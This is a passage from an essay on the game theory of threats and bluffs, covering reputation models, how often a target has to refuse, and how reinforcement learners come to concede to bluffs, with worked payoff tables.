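Now suppose the target in the second-to-last round refuses. If ordinary threateners never punished at this point, the last target would infer from a punishment that the threatener was tough, and would concede. An ordinary threatener would then gain by punishing, since it would lose 1 and collect 2. If ordinary threateners always punished, the last target would still put the chance of toughness at 10% after a punishment and refuse, so the threatener would have wasted its 1. In equilibrium, an ordinary threatener punishes one time in six. The overall chance of punishment is then 0.1 + 0.9/6 = 0.25, and a target who sees a punishment raises the chance of toughness to 0.1/0.25 =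 0.4. At 40%, the last target does equally well by conceding or refusing. It concedes half the time, so the threatener collects 1 on average, which offsets the 1 it lost by punishing.

The same method gives the earlier rounds:

| Rounds left, including this one | Chance that the threatener punishes a refusal | What the target does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 100% | Concedes |
| 3 | 62.5% | Concedes |
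| 2 | 25% | Refuses |
| 1, after a punishment | 40% | Concedes half the time |
| 1, after an unpunished refusal | 0% | Refuses |

In a game of 100 rounds, the first 98 targets concede and the threatener collects 196 without punishing anybody, although it is probably an ordinary player. Kreps and Wilson derive the general rule that a target with n rounds left concedes if the chance of a tough type is above (c/h)ⁿ, which here is 0.4ⁿ. This threshold shrinks so quickly as n grows that a chance of one in a thousand is enough to make targets concede in all but the last seven rounds. If punishing reduces the threatener's payoff by 3, as it did originally, the early rounds look the same but the ending is more complicated, because a single concession no longer makes up for the loss from a punishment.

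Kreps and Wilson add that nothing changes if one target plays all the rounds. This is a problem for the test described above, under which a target with m = 0.1 should refuse at once. While at least four rounds remain, the target learns nothing from refusing, because both types of threatener punish. The threatener would carry out these early threats, so it is bluffing only about its type. The threats become bluffs near the end, when the threatener has too few future concessions left to protect.

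Milgrom and Roberts find the same pattern with a different kind of doubt. In their model, the firm definitely loses by fighting, but its rivals see a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As this chance goes to zero, so does the chance that the firm has to fight anybody, but the deterrent effect doesn't disappear. A long record without punishments is therefore weak evidence that a threat is empty. They mention the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used in price wars against newcomers early in the twentieth century, though they admit it is hard to tell whether the companies did this to warn off others.

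The models also give the target some help, because a threatener loses this sort of reputation completely the first time it lets a refusal pass. Kreps and Wilson admit that they built this fragility into their model and that it makes the reputation more valuable. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result from a long game by choosing which small doubt to add, and game theory gives no way to identify the right one. A target should conclude that an ordinary threatener may punish, but not that 10% or one in a thousand is the correct figure for its own case.

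### When the target has a reputation too

So far, only the threatener has had private information. Kreps and Wilson also consider a target who might prefer being punished to conceding. An ordinary target can then pretend to have this preference by refusing, just as an ordinary threatener pretends to be tough by punishing.

The result is a war of attrition. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, and the longer one side holds out, the more the other suspects it will never stop. Suppose 100 rounds remain. The target loses 3 by fighting for another round instead of conceding, but gains about 200 if the threatener gives up. The target is therefore willing to continue if the chance of the threatener giving up is at least about 3/200, or 1.5%, per round. The same figures apply to the threatener, which loses 3 per round by fighting and gains about 200 if the target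 gives up.

Because the two players' stakes happen to match in the demand game, the player who starts with the stronger reputation has the advantage. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 20% chance that the target is unyielding, and the target thinks there is a 10% chance that the threatener is tough. In the version of the model with many very short rounds, the threatener then backs down immediately half of the time. If it doesn't, the target's estimate that it is tough rises to 20%, and their reputations are equal. The fight may then continue until about a third of the game is left, by which point any ordinary player has given up. If the starting numbers are reversed, the target gives in immediately half of the time.

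This requires a stubborn target, a threatener who thinks that some targets really are unyielding, and enough future rounds for the target to gain from a reputation. If each target plays only once, it has little reason to suffer a punishment to make things easier for later targets. Kreps and Wilson find that in such a game, an ordinary target who comes first nearly always gives in.

Being able to issue threats can hurt a player in this kind of contest. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) studies two bargainers who sometimes get the chance to force a decision with an ultimatum. A bargainer with a justified claim always takes the chance, while one without can concede, wait or bluff. The opportunity can speed up reputation building, but it can also slow it down, because a player who might have issued an ultimatum and didn't looks less like somebody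 with a justified claim.

### How often a target has to refuse

A target whose habits are visible to threateners can aim at something else, which is to refuse often enough that making threats doesn't pay. Against a threatener who carries out every threat, that means refusing at least a share g/(g + k) of demands, the 40% at which implicit extortion stops being profitable in the demand game. If the threatener punishes only a share s of refusals, a refusal costs it s · k on average instead of k, and the target has to refuse at least a share

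g/(g + s · k)

This limit rises as the threatener punishes less:

| Share of refusals punished | Share of demands the target must refuse |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 0% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the threatener never punishes, so it gains whenever the target concedes and loses nothing when the target refuses. The target can therefore make bluffs worthless only by refusing every time. Conceding to even one demand in a thousand still gives the threatener an average of 0.002 per demand. In practice, this rule is slightly too strict, since sending a demand takes some effort. If that effort reduces the threatener's payoff by 0.1 per demand, the target can safely concede to one in twenty.

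A target can also try to raise the threatener's costs. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and has a button that would destroy his $10,000 at a cost of $500 to her. By the formula, Bob has to refuse two-thirds of such demands. If Bob has a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, and he is certain to press it when she presses hers, her cost rises to $2,500 and he has to refuse only 29%.

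That still doesn't deter bluffs, because Alice can avoid the cost by not pressing her button. The essay suggests that a target might punish the threat itself, whether or not the threatener follows through. If Bob pressed his button every time he refused, each refused bluff would cost Alice $2,000, and he could deter bluffs by refusing a third of the time. But his button also destroys $1,000 of his own money, so Alice may think his threat to press it is a bluff.

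### What poker settles and threats don't

Poker players face the same calculation. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player with a worthless hand bets $100. If the opponent folds, the bluffer wins the pot, and if the opponent calls, the bluffer loses the bet. The bluff makes money if the opponent folds more than half the time, so the opponent should call at least half the time. In general the required calling frequency is

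pot/(pot + bet)

The calling frequency is again g/(g + k), where the gain g is the pot and the cost k is the bet. With a $50 bet into the same pot, the bluffer risks less, so the opponent has to call two-thirds of the time. As the bet shrinks toward zero, the frequency rises toward 100%, as it does for the threatener who never punishes.

A poker player puts the bet on the table before the opponent answers, and loses it under the rules if the opponent calls and has the better cards. A threatener whose bluff fails can walk away without a loss. It loses something only if it chooses to carry out the punishment, in which case the threat wasn't a bluff in that round.

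Poker between two players is also a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Programs can learn to bluff well in such games through equilibrium self-play, playing against copies of themselves until neither side can improve by changing its strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees that payoff on average against any opponent. If two no-regret learners play each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Programs trained this way learn the right amount of bluffing and calling without anyone having to specify it.

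None of these guarantees carries over to the demand game, because a punishment hurts both players. Kreps and Wilson point out that a single round of the chain-store game already has two equilibria. In the demand game, these are one where the target refuses and the threatener doesn't punish, and one where the target concedes because the threatener's policy is to punish refusal. We can rule out the second in a single round by considering what the threatener would do after a refusal, but self-play doesn't necessarily rule it out. Once the target has learned to concede, the threatener earns the same under either policy and has no reason to drop the one that punishes. Which equilibrium two learners reach can depend on where they start. A game without a known end has even more equilibria. Milgrom and Roberts note that a chain facing an endless series of rivals has an equilibrium with a credible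 threat and many others.

The opponent a player meets after training also matters. Two poker players who learned separate equilibria can play each other and both still get the equilibrium payoff. But if a target that learned to refuse meets a threatener that learned to punish, they get −5 and −3.

The target also can't protect itself by choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, as a poker player can by playing an equilibrium strategy. In the demand game, that strategy is to give in every time, because refusing can lead to −5 while conceding never leads to anything worse than −2.

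### Conceding with a limited probability

A target that always refuses does badly against someone who sincerely disagrees about what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI, has suggested a compromise for this game.

Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer gets 6p on average. This is less than the fair $5 as long as

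p < 5/6

If the proposer offers $4 out of $10, the responder can accept slightly less than five times out of six, and the proposer still gains nothing over an even split. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a formula that sets the chance of acceptance at 83%, which leaves the responder with about $3.30 on average. A responder who rejected everything below $5 would get nothing from the same offer. For an offer of $1, the limit on the chance of acceptance falls to 5/9.

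Mikhail Samin has proposed using the same rule for threats and commitments in general. The target works out a fair outcome, then gives in just rarely enough that the other player would have done better by accepting it. If the other player gets D when its demand succeeds, F in the fair outcome and L when the target refuses, the target should concede with a probability below

(F − L)/(D − L)

Samin's main example is a game of Chicken in which each driver gets −100 if they crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. He takes the fair outcome to be 2 each, which the drivers can reach on average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves.

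| Situation | D | F | L | Concede with a probability below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of $4 out of $10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Samin's game of Chicken | 5 | 2 | −100 | 97% |
| Demand game, with a threat that is carried out | 2 | 0 | −3 | 3/5 |
| Demand game, with a bluff | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows agree with the refusal frequencies above. Conceding less than 60% of the time means refusing more than 40%, and no rate of giving in is safe when the bluffer loses nothing by bluffing. Samin therefore recommends that a target who knows nothing about the other player's payoffs never give in.

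The post *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule at work. The writer gave their boss a list of the chances that they would stay in the job after each possible performance rating. They got an average rating, for which the chance was 90%, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. In the discussion of the post, one reader objects that a rational proposer would offer just as much to somebody who flatly rejected anything below half. That is true, but the rule's advantage lies in what happens when somebody makes a low offer anyway. The same reader makes a better point, that optimists may offer too little because they hope to be lucky. Another reader warns that in most workplaces people would see the dice as a nasty trick and stop trusting the person who rolled them.

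The limit of 5/6 also holds only if the proposer knows which responder it is facing. Yudkowsky considers a responder who accepts $3 with a probability of 70%, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90, less than the $5 from an even split. But if more than one responder in fourteen is a "dove" who accepts $3 with a probability of 90%, the average rises above $5 and low offers become profitable. The other responders then have to reject more often to make up for the doves. People in experiments seem to be harsher than the rule requires. In the results Yudkowsky reports, they accept $4 in 79% of cases, just under the limit, but accept $3 in only 45%, when the rule would allow up to 71%. However, people who score well on a test of reflective thinking accept $4 in 92% of cases, so a proposer earns more by offering them $4 than by offering $5.

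A threatener also can't easily check that the target is following the rule. A responder who accepts $4 five times out of six will accept ten such offers in a row about 16% of the time, which looks to the proposer the same as always giving in. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody has derived the rule from more basic principles, and it needs some prior idea of what is fair.

The most serious problem is that the other player can commit first. A player who can no longer change their offer will not respond to the target's probabilities. Yudkowsky and Samin would both apply the rule to such a player anyway, since otherwise everybody would have a reason to become one. But DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that each side has an incentive to make its decisions depend less on the other's. If a target can gain by ignoring the threatener's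 commitment, a threatener can hope to gain by ignoring the target's. DiGiovanni calls the existing proposals promising but thinks they still have problems with incentives and with making commitments credible.

In Samin's game of Chicken, a target who follows the rule swerves 97% of the time against a driver who never swerves, and gets about −4 on average. A target who always swerves gets −1. If the driver would respond to the rule by agreeing to the coin toss, the target gets 2 by following it and −1 by always swerving. Following the rule therefore lowers the target's payoff by about 3 in the first case and raises it by 3 in the second, so it is better on average only if more than half of the drivers who would otherwise threaten the target would agree to the coin toss.

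## How a learner comes to concede to a bluff

Unlike a player who reasons about the threatener, a payoff learner never considers whether a threat is worth testing. It refuses only as long as refusing has the higher estimated payoff, and a single punishment can lower that estimate enough that it never refuses again.

Suppose the threatener in the demand game punishes one refusal in five, picked at random. This is a bluff, because the target loses an average of 1 per round by refusing and 2 by conceding. The target has a learning rate of 0.5 and doesn't explore. It correctly estimates the value of conceding at −2. Its estimate for refusing starts at 0 and stays there until the first punishment, which comes at the fifth refusal on average. As in the earlier calculation, the estimate then drops to −2.5, and the target concedes in every round after that.

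Over 1,000 rounds, the learner loses about 1,995, roughly twice what it would have lost by always refusing. The threatener loses 3 by punishing once and gains about 1,990. If the learner had kept refusing, the threatener would have lost 0.6 per round.

### Why the estimate stays wrong

The true average payoff for refusing is −1, so the learner's estimate of −2.5 is too low. But the learner revises that estimate only after refusing, and it no longer refuses. Its new evidence is all about conceding, and is accurate. If the threatener stopped punishing refusals, the learner's payoffs would not change.

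If the learner instead overestimates the payoff from refusing, it corrects the mistake through experience. For example, if the threatener punishes every refusal and the learner's estimate for refusing is 0, the learner refuses, gets −5 and lowers the estimate.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They show that any process that repeats what has worked so far, including learning and competitive selection, ends up biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. Refusing a bluffer is risky because it usually loses nothing but sometimes loses 5, while conceding always loses 2. The learner may therefore seem to dislike risk, although its rule only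 tracks averages. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, describe the same kind of lasting bias in people who make repeated decisions from experience.

The learner also can't work out from its own record how much it is losing. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, defines a player's disappointment as what its best available strategy would have earned, given how the opponent would have reacted, minus what the player actually earned. The conceding learner's disappointment is about 1 per round, but to calculate this during the game, it would need to know how the threatener would have reacted to refusals it never made. Crandall shows that no algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment against an unknown opponent.

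### Self-confirming equilibrium

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about whatever happens when the players follow their strategies. The players can still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise, because nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

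If we treat the learner's estimates as beliefs, the situation after the first punishment fits this definition. The learner believes that refusing would be worse than conceding, so it concedes and never sees evidence against that belief. The threatener expects concessions and gets them. This is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the other's actual strategy. The threatener would punish only one refusal in five, so the learner's best response is to refuse.

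An observer who sees only an unbroken series of concessions, though, can't tell this game from one in which the threatener would punish every refusal. In that other game, conceding is a Nash equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg claimed that, under some extra conditions, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved that theorem with a counterexample and repaired it.

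Self-confirming equilibrium shows where learning can stop, but not how often it stops there. It also allows beliefs that a better-informed player would reject. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that it ignores what players know about each other's payoffs, which a stricter version, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, takes into account. A target that knows the threatener's payoffs can dismiss the threat in a single round of the demand game, but a payoff learner keeps no estimate of those payoffs.

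### Which false beliefs survive testing

A more capable learner could stop conceding to a bluff by deliberately testing its beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, ask which false beliefs would survive among people who are rational, patient and willing to experiment.

Their example is a law in the Code of Hammurabi, under which a person accused of a crime leaped into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser got the house. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law relied on the superstition that guilty people are more likely to drown. Telling everybody that lightning strikes criminals would have been simpler, because it needs no judges or witnesses, and it would deter crime just as well if people believed it.

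Patient young people would commit a few crimes to see what happens, and would soon find out that the lightning story was false. Under the river law, people who commit crimes really do get accused and often drown, so they learn to avoid crime. The false belief under this law is about what happens to somebody who accuses an innocent person. A witness can test that belief only after a crime has occurred. Since crimes are rare, a witness who learned the truth would probably wait a long time to use it, so the test isn't worth the risk.

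In the model behind this argument, people live for many periods, meet a random stranger in each one and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Superstition and Rational Learning* proves that in simple games with at most two moves, very patient learners reach the outcome found by working backwards from the last move. A single round of the demand game is such a game, and working backwards shows that the target should refuse. A population of patient targets would therefore learn that the threat is empty.

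This conclusion depends heavily on the random meetings. A threatener gains nothing by punishing if it will never see the same target again and its next target knows nothing about its past. In a repeated game, as we saw earlier, it can gain by punishing the tests.

### Exploration

Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, say that a learner in a repeated game has to limit its losses, choose well given its current beliefs and take calculated risks. Its settings determine how it balances these aims. We can calculate each setting's effect in the demand game. From here on, the figures for that game are our own calculations, not experimental results.

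Exploration is the most direct remedy. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* distinguishes passive learning, in which people see the results of what they do anyway, from active learning, in which they try something different to see what happens. It adds that people often have little incentive to experiment and can get stuck as a result. A learner with an exploration rate experiments regardless of incentive.

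At an exploration rate of 0.1, the learner still refuses one demand in twenty after giving in. With a learning rate of 0.5, one unpunished refusal is usually enough to make it resist again, and it then keeps refusing, apart from random moves, until the next punishment. In the long run this gives:

| Exploration rate | Share of the bluffer's demands that the learner concedes | Average loss per round to the bluffer | Average loss per round to a threatener who always punishes |
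|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.80 | 2.15 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 1.57 | 2.45 |

Exploration is only a limited help. A single punishment immediately stops the learner from refusing except when it explores, and at an exploration rate of 0.1, it takes about 25 rounds on average for a random refusal to go unpunished. Against a threatener who punishes, the learner's payoff is 3 lower for each exploratory refusal than for conceding. Exploring at a rate of 0.1 is worthwhile only if more than about 43% of the threateners the learner meets are bluffers like this one.

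A learner that never stops exploring has one lasting protection. Its estimate for refusing is a weighted average of past results, so a threatener can keep that estimate below −2 indefinitely only by punishing at least 40% of refusals, and a threat carried out that often is no longer a bluff.

Designers often reduce exploration as training goes on, and a threatener who knows this can punish refusals until exploration ends. Suppose the learner explores at a rate of 0.1 for 1,000 rounds and then stops. The threatener punishes about 50 refusals, which lowers its payoff by 150. After that it can stop punishing and gain 2 per round for the rest of the game.

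### Learning rate

With a lower learning rate, each punishment changes the learner's estimate less. Below, the learner's estimate of the value of refusing starts either at 0 or at −1, its correct value against the bluffer.

| Learning rate | Punishments in a row before the learner concedes, starting from 0 | Extra loss if every refusal brings punishment | Punishments in a row before it concedes, starting from −1 |
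|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 153 | 29 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate stays near −1 until several punishments happen to fall close together. A run of three takes about 155 refusals on average, so a learner that doesn't explore will usually give in within a few hundred rounds. At a rate of 0.01, such a learner practically never gives in to this bluffer. Slower learning also makes exploration more useful. With an exploration rate of 0.1, cutting the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the share of demands the learner concedes from 80% to roughly a third.

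Denrell and March also conclude, more generally, that slower or less precise learning weakens the hot stove effect but makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad. In the demand game, this persistence produces the extra loss shown in the table.

A learner with a low learning rate can also take longer to notice that a real threat has become a bluff. Suppose a threatener punishes refusals until the learner's estimate of the value of refusing is close to −5, and then stops punishing them. With a learning rate of 0.5, the learner needs two unpunished refusals before it prefers refusing again. With a rate of 0.1 it needs nine, and with 0.01 it needs 92. At an exploration rate of 0.1, reaching those counts takes about 40, 180 and 1,840 rounds.

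Many learners start with a high learning rate and lower it as evidence accumulates. The simplest version averages all its results for refusing. Without exploration, it gives in as soon as more than 40% of its refusals have been punished. Against our random bluffer, it has about a 43% chance of ever giving in. Most of that risk comes at the start, with a 36% chance that the learner gives in after its first or second refusal.

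An informed threatener would deliberately punish the first refusal. It would lose 3, and the learner would concede from then on. If it waited until the learner had refused 100 times without punishment, it would have to punish 67 refusals in a row, losing 201, to get the same result.

### Starting estimates

Designers can protect an averaging learner against early bad luck by giving its starting estimate some weight. If the learner starts as though it had already refused five times without punishment, its chance of ever giving in to the random bluffer drops from 43% to about 1%. Against a threatener who always punishes, it gives in after four refusals instead of one, and so loses only 9 more in total.

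This is a good trade against a bluffer who punishes at random, but an informed threatener can punish the first four refusals, losing 12 in total, and never punish again.

With a fixed learning rate, a high starting estimate falls even without punishment. If the learner starts with an estimate of +10 for refusing and a learning rate of 0.5, ten unpunished refusals bring the estimate down to 0.01. A threatener who let those ten pass could then make the learner concede with a single punishment.

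A starting estimate below −2 is much worse. The learner may have acquired it from an earlier opponent, or from a designer who took the threat seriously. Without exploration, the learner concedes in every round, and the threatener never has to punish it.

### Discounting

In Q-learning, the discount factor only changes how much the learner counts the payoffs it already expects. The formula adds no value for gaining information, so caring more about the future does not make the learner more willing to test a threat. Patience has that effect only if the learner plans its experiments, as people do in *Superstition and Rational Learning*. Impatient people in that model choose whatever looks best now, and can hold on to many kinds of false belief.

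Even for a planner, testing a threat is worth less when the next demand is further away. The earlier calculation of when to refuse once assumes a demand in every round. Under that assumption, a target with a discount factor of 0.9 should test a threat if the chance that it is real is below 0.87. If demands come only every tenth round, the limit falls to about 0.51, so a target that is rarely threatened is easier to bluff.

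A patient planner runs more tests against threateners who do punish, and it loses 3 on each failed test. A threatener who knows that its target is patient will also expect it to test early, while there is still plenty of time to use the results, and can make sure to punish those tests.

### Memory of who threatened and what followed

Suppose half of all threateners always punish a refusal and the other half never do. A learner that keeps a single estimate of the payoff from refusing, whoever makes the threat, gets punished for half of its refusals. It loses 2.5 on average when it refuses, so it tends to concede to everybody and lose 2 per round. If it keeps a separate estimate for each threatener, it can refuse the bluffers and lose only 1 per round on average. Without separate estimates, the bluffers gain because other threateners took losses to punish the learner.

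Keeping separate records means the learner has to start again with every newcomer. At a learning rate of 0.1, it suffers five punishments from each threatener that carries out its threats, an extra loss of 15 per threatener. This approach isn't worthwhile if most threateners make only a few demands. A bluffer can also exploit the separate records by impersonating a threatener with a history of punishing.

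It also helps if the learner remembers when the punishments happened. If they all came long ago, and the learner has conceded ever since, they are weak evidence of what the threatener would do now. The learner can account for this by letting an estimate fade while it goes untested. Denrell and March list less reliable recall among the things that weaken the hot stove effect, and the learners in Littman and Stone's Chicken experiments seem to have done something similar by accident when they went back to defecting every few dozen rounds.

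For example, the estimate for refusing could shrink by 1% each time the learner concedes. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no random exploration, a learner facing a threatener who always punishes would then refuse once every 57 rounds, losing about an extra 0.05 per round. Against the bluffer, it would still concede 87% of the time. A threatener who knew the schedule could lose 3 by punishing each refusal and collect 112 before the next one.

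### Slow learning as a commitment

Each time a threatener punishes the learner, it lowers its own payoff, and it must keep punishing until the learner concedes. With a learning rate of 0.01, the learner holds out for 51 punishments. These lower the threatener's payoff by 153, which takes 77 concessions to recover, so the threatener gains only if the game lasts at least 128 rounds. In a shorter game, a threatener who knows the learning rate has no reason to start. The slow learner then does as well as a player committed to refusing, even though it would eventually have conceded.

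A learner's learning rate can deter a threatener only if the threatener knows about it in advance, just as throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken works only if the other driver sees it. Otherwise the learner takes the punishments without deterring anyone.

Now suppose the threatener learns as well. At the start of each round it decides whether to punish a refusal. Its estimate for the policy of punishing starts at 2, its payoff when the target concedes. It drops the policy when this estimate falls below 0, its payoff from letting a refusal pass. The target's estimates start as before, and neither player explores. Over 200 rounds, the totals are:

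| Target's learning rate | Threatener's learning rate | Rounds with punishment | Target's total | Threatener's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | −25 | −15 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 | −415 | +375 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | −415 | +375 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 51 | −553 | +145 |

When the learning rates differ, the player that learns more slowly wins. When both are slow, they hurt each other for 51 rounds before anything changes, and the target's total is the worst in the table. In Chicken generally, each player gains by learning more slowly than the other, but if both learn slowly, the crashes go on for longer. Littman and Stone describe this as a second game of Chicken, in which each player tries to hold off learning until the last possible moment.

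In the two cases with equal learning rates, both players give up in the same round. From then on, the threatener would not carry out its threat if the target refused, but the target has stopped refusing and never learns this. It concedes to a bluff for the rest of the game, although nobody planned one.

Slow learning can also hinder cooperation between people. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, Bereby-Meyer and Roth added random noise, which is known to slow learning, to some players' payoffs. These players learned to cooperate much less well, even though they could see each other's past actions perfectly. When one player is slow to learn to cooperate, the other benefits less from cooperating and so finds it harder to learn to cooperate too. In one-time games against a series of different opponents, the noise instead slowed the decline of cooperation. The experiment involved no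 threats, so it supports only the general point that one player's slow learning affects what the other learns.

### The Red King effect

Biologists have studied a similar advantage of slowness in evolution. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, species that evolve together gain by evolving quickly. However, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that when two species benefit from each other, the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. They explain that slow evolution in effect "ties the hands" of a species, which allows it to commit to threats.

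*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) restates the model with explicit payoffs for two strategies, which we can call demanding and yielding. If one side demands and the other yields, the demanding side gets 2 and the yielding side gets 1. If both demand, they get nothing, and if both yield, each gets k. When k is between 1 and 2, the payoffs have the same order as in Chicken, and the slower population reaches its preferred outcome from a larger set of starting points. When k is below 1, the faster population has the advantage.

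When k = 1.5, demanding is the better strategy only if less than a third of the other population demands. If both populations start well above a third, demanding does badly in both, and the share that demands usually falls below a third first in the faster population. Demanding then becomes profitable for the slower population, which ends up with the payoff of 2. If both start below a third, the faster population usually takes up demanding first and wins. The first case has four times as many starting points as the second, which favors the slower population. For k below 1, the threshold is above one half, so the second case has more starting points and the faster population is favored.

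The advantage may not last. Veller and colleagues added chance and rare mutations to the model, which occasionally move the populations from one outcome to the other. In their numerical examples of the version that resembles Chicken, a population does better in the short run if it has longer generations, weaker natural selection or fewer members. In the long run, generation length makes no difference, and the population with stronger selection or more members does better.

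Other changes to the model can remove the effect. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can give the advantage to the faster-evolving species. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* shows that the effect may not persist when more than two individuals interact at once.

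Groups can learn at different speeds simply because they differ in size. *The Cultural Red Queen and the Cultural Red King* considers a minority and a majority who learn to bargain with each other. If the minority is a tenth of the population and people meet at random, its members deal with the majority in nine encounters out of ten, while members of the majority deal with the minority in only one out of ten. The minority therefore learns faster how to deal with the other group, and often gets the worse deal.

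## Choosing a disposition instead of an act

A slow learner can deter threateners who know how long it would hold out, without having to refuse any threats. A target that practises indirect maximization seeks this deterrence deliberately, by choosing whichever standing rule for answering threats would leave it best off overall.

### The argument and its premises

If many threateners are responsive and can tell how a target is disposed to answer, perhaps from its record or reputation, they will leave a known refuser alone. Committed threateners will still punish it, so it loses 5 to each of them where a conceder would lose 2. If these extra losses are smaller than the losses it avoids by receiving fewer threats, the target does better with a disposition to refuse, even though some of its refusals lose more than conceding would have.

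Suppose a share f of threateners is committed and the rest threaten only targets that would concede. A target that always concedes loses 2 per threatener, while one that always refuses loses an average of 5f per threatener. Always refusing therefore loses less when f is below 0.4. For example, with 100 threateners and f = 0.2, a target that always concedes receives 100 demands and loses 200, while one that always refuses receives 20 demands and loses 100.

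Each of those 20 refusals left the refuser 3 worse off than conceding would have, for a total of 60. The refuser still comes out ahead because the other 80 threateners left it alone, which saved it 160. But those avoided losses don't appear in its payoffs. In its experience, every threat is real and every refusal is punished, so a learner that judged its disposition by the results of its refusals would soon give it up.

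### When threateners misjudge the target

Now suppose that a responsive threatener recognises a refuser only with probability t. If it fails to, it makes its demand, and we assume that it then carries out the punishment. The refuser's average loss per threatener becomes

5 × (f + (1 − f)(1 − t))

With f = 0.2 and t = 0.9, this is 1.4, and refusing is still better than conceding. With t = 0.7, it is 2.2, and refusing is worse.

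| Share of committed threateners | Loss from refusing at t = 1 | At t = 0.9 | At t = 0.7 | At t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 2.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 2.55 | 3.25 |

Conceding loses 2 in every cell. Refusing does better only when t(1 − f) is above 0.6, meaning more than 60% of threateners are both responsive and correctly informed. In general, the threshold is 1 − c/h. If the target lost 20 from the punishment instead of 5, the threshold would be 90%, so a disposition to refuse is hardest to justify where the punishments are most severe.

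The assumption that mistaken threateners always punish is pessimistic, since punishing lowers their own payoff. With f = 0.2 and t = 0.7, refusing is again the better choice if mistaken threateners back down more than one time in six. Whoever chooses the disposition has to estimate this rate as well as f and t, and the target's own record is little help. A target punished by both committed and misinformed threateners can't tell them apart, so it doesn't know whether to advertise its disposition better or abandon it.

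A target would do better still by looking like a refuser but conceding when a threat comes anyway. With f = 0.2 and t = 1, such a target would lose 2 to each committed threatener and nothing to the others, for a total of 40 instead of 100. However, if many targets did this, threateners could infer very little from a target looking like a refuser. The philosophical defence of indirect maximization therefore depends on people being unable to fake their dispositions reliably.

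### Constrained maximization

Gauthier first developed that defence for cooperation. He contrasts a straightforward maximizer, his term for a direct maximizer, with a constrained maximizer, which cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, even though it could get more by cheating them. According to Parfit, Gauthier answered the worry about faking by saying that people are too translucent to hide their intentions reliably, so being trustworthy is better on balance than pretending to be.

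We can check how translucent they have to be. In Philipps's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 3 for cheating a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for being the one cheated. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p and cooperate, and otherwise they both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, it is fooled with probability q and otherwise defects. The average payoffs are

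constrained: 1 + p/2 − q/2

straightforward: 1 + q

Constraint is the better disposition if p is more than three times q. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, p has to be more than eleven times q, because they have fewer partners to gain from and more cheats to guard against. As with refusing threats, the value of the disposition depends on who else is in the population and how well they can recognize it.

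### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Gauthier's *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) uses the same idea to defend threats of nuclear retaliation. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) describes the problem facing a superpower's leader who wants as little harm done as possible. The leader can lower the odds of a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since the enemy can read the leader's character and would see through a bluff. But once an attack has happened, retaliating would only add to the harm.

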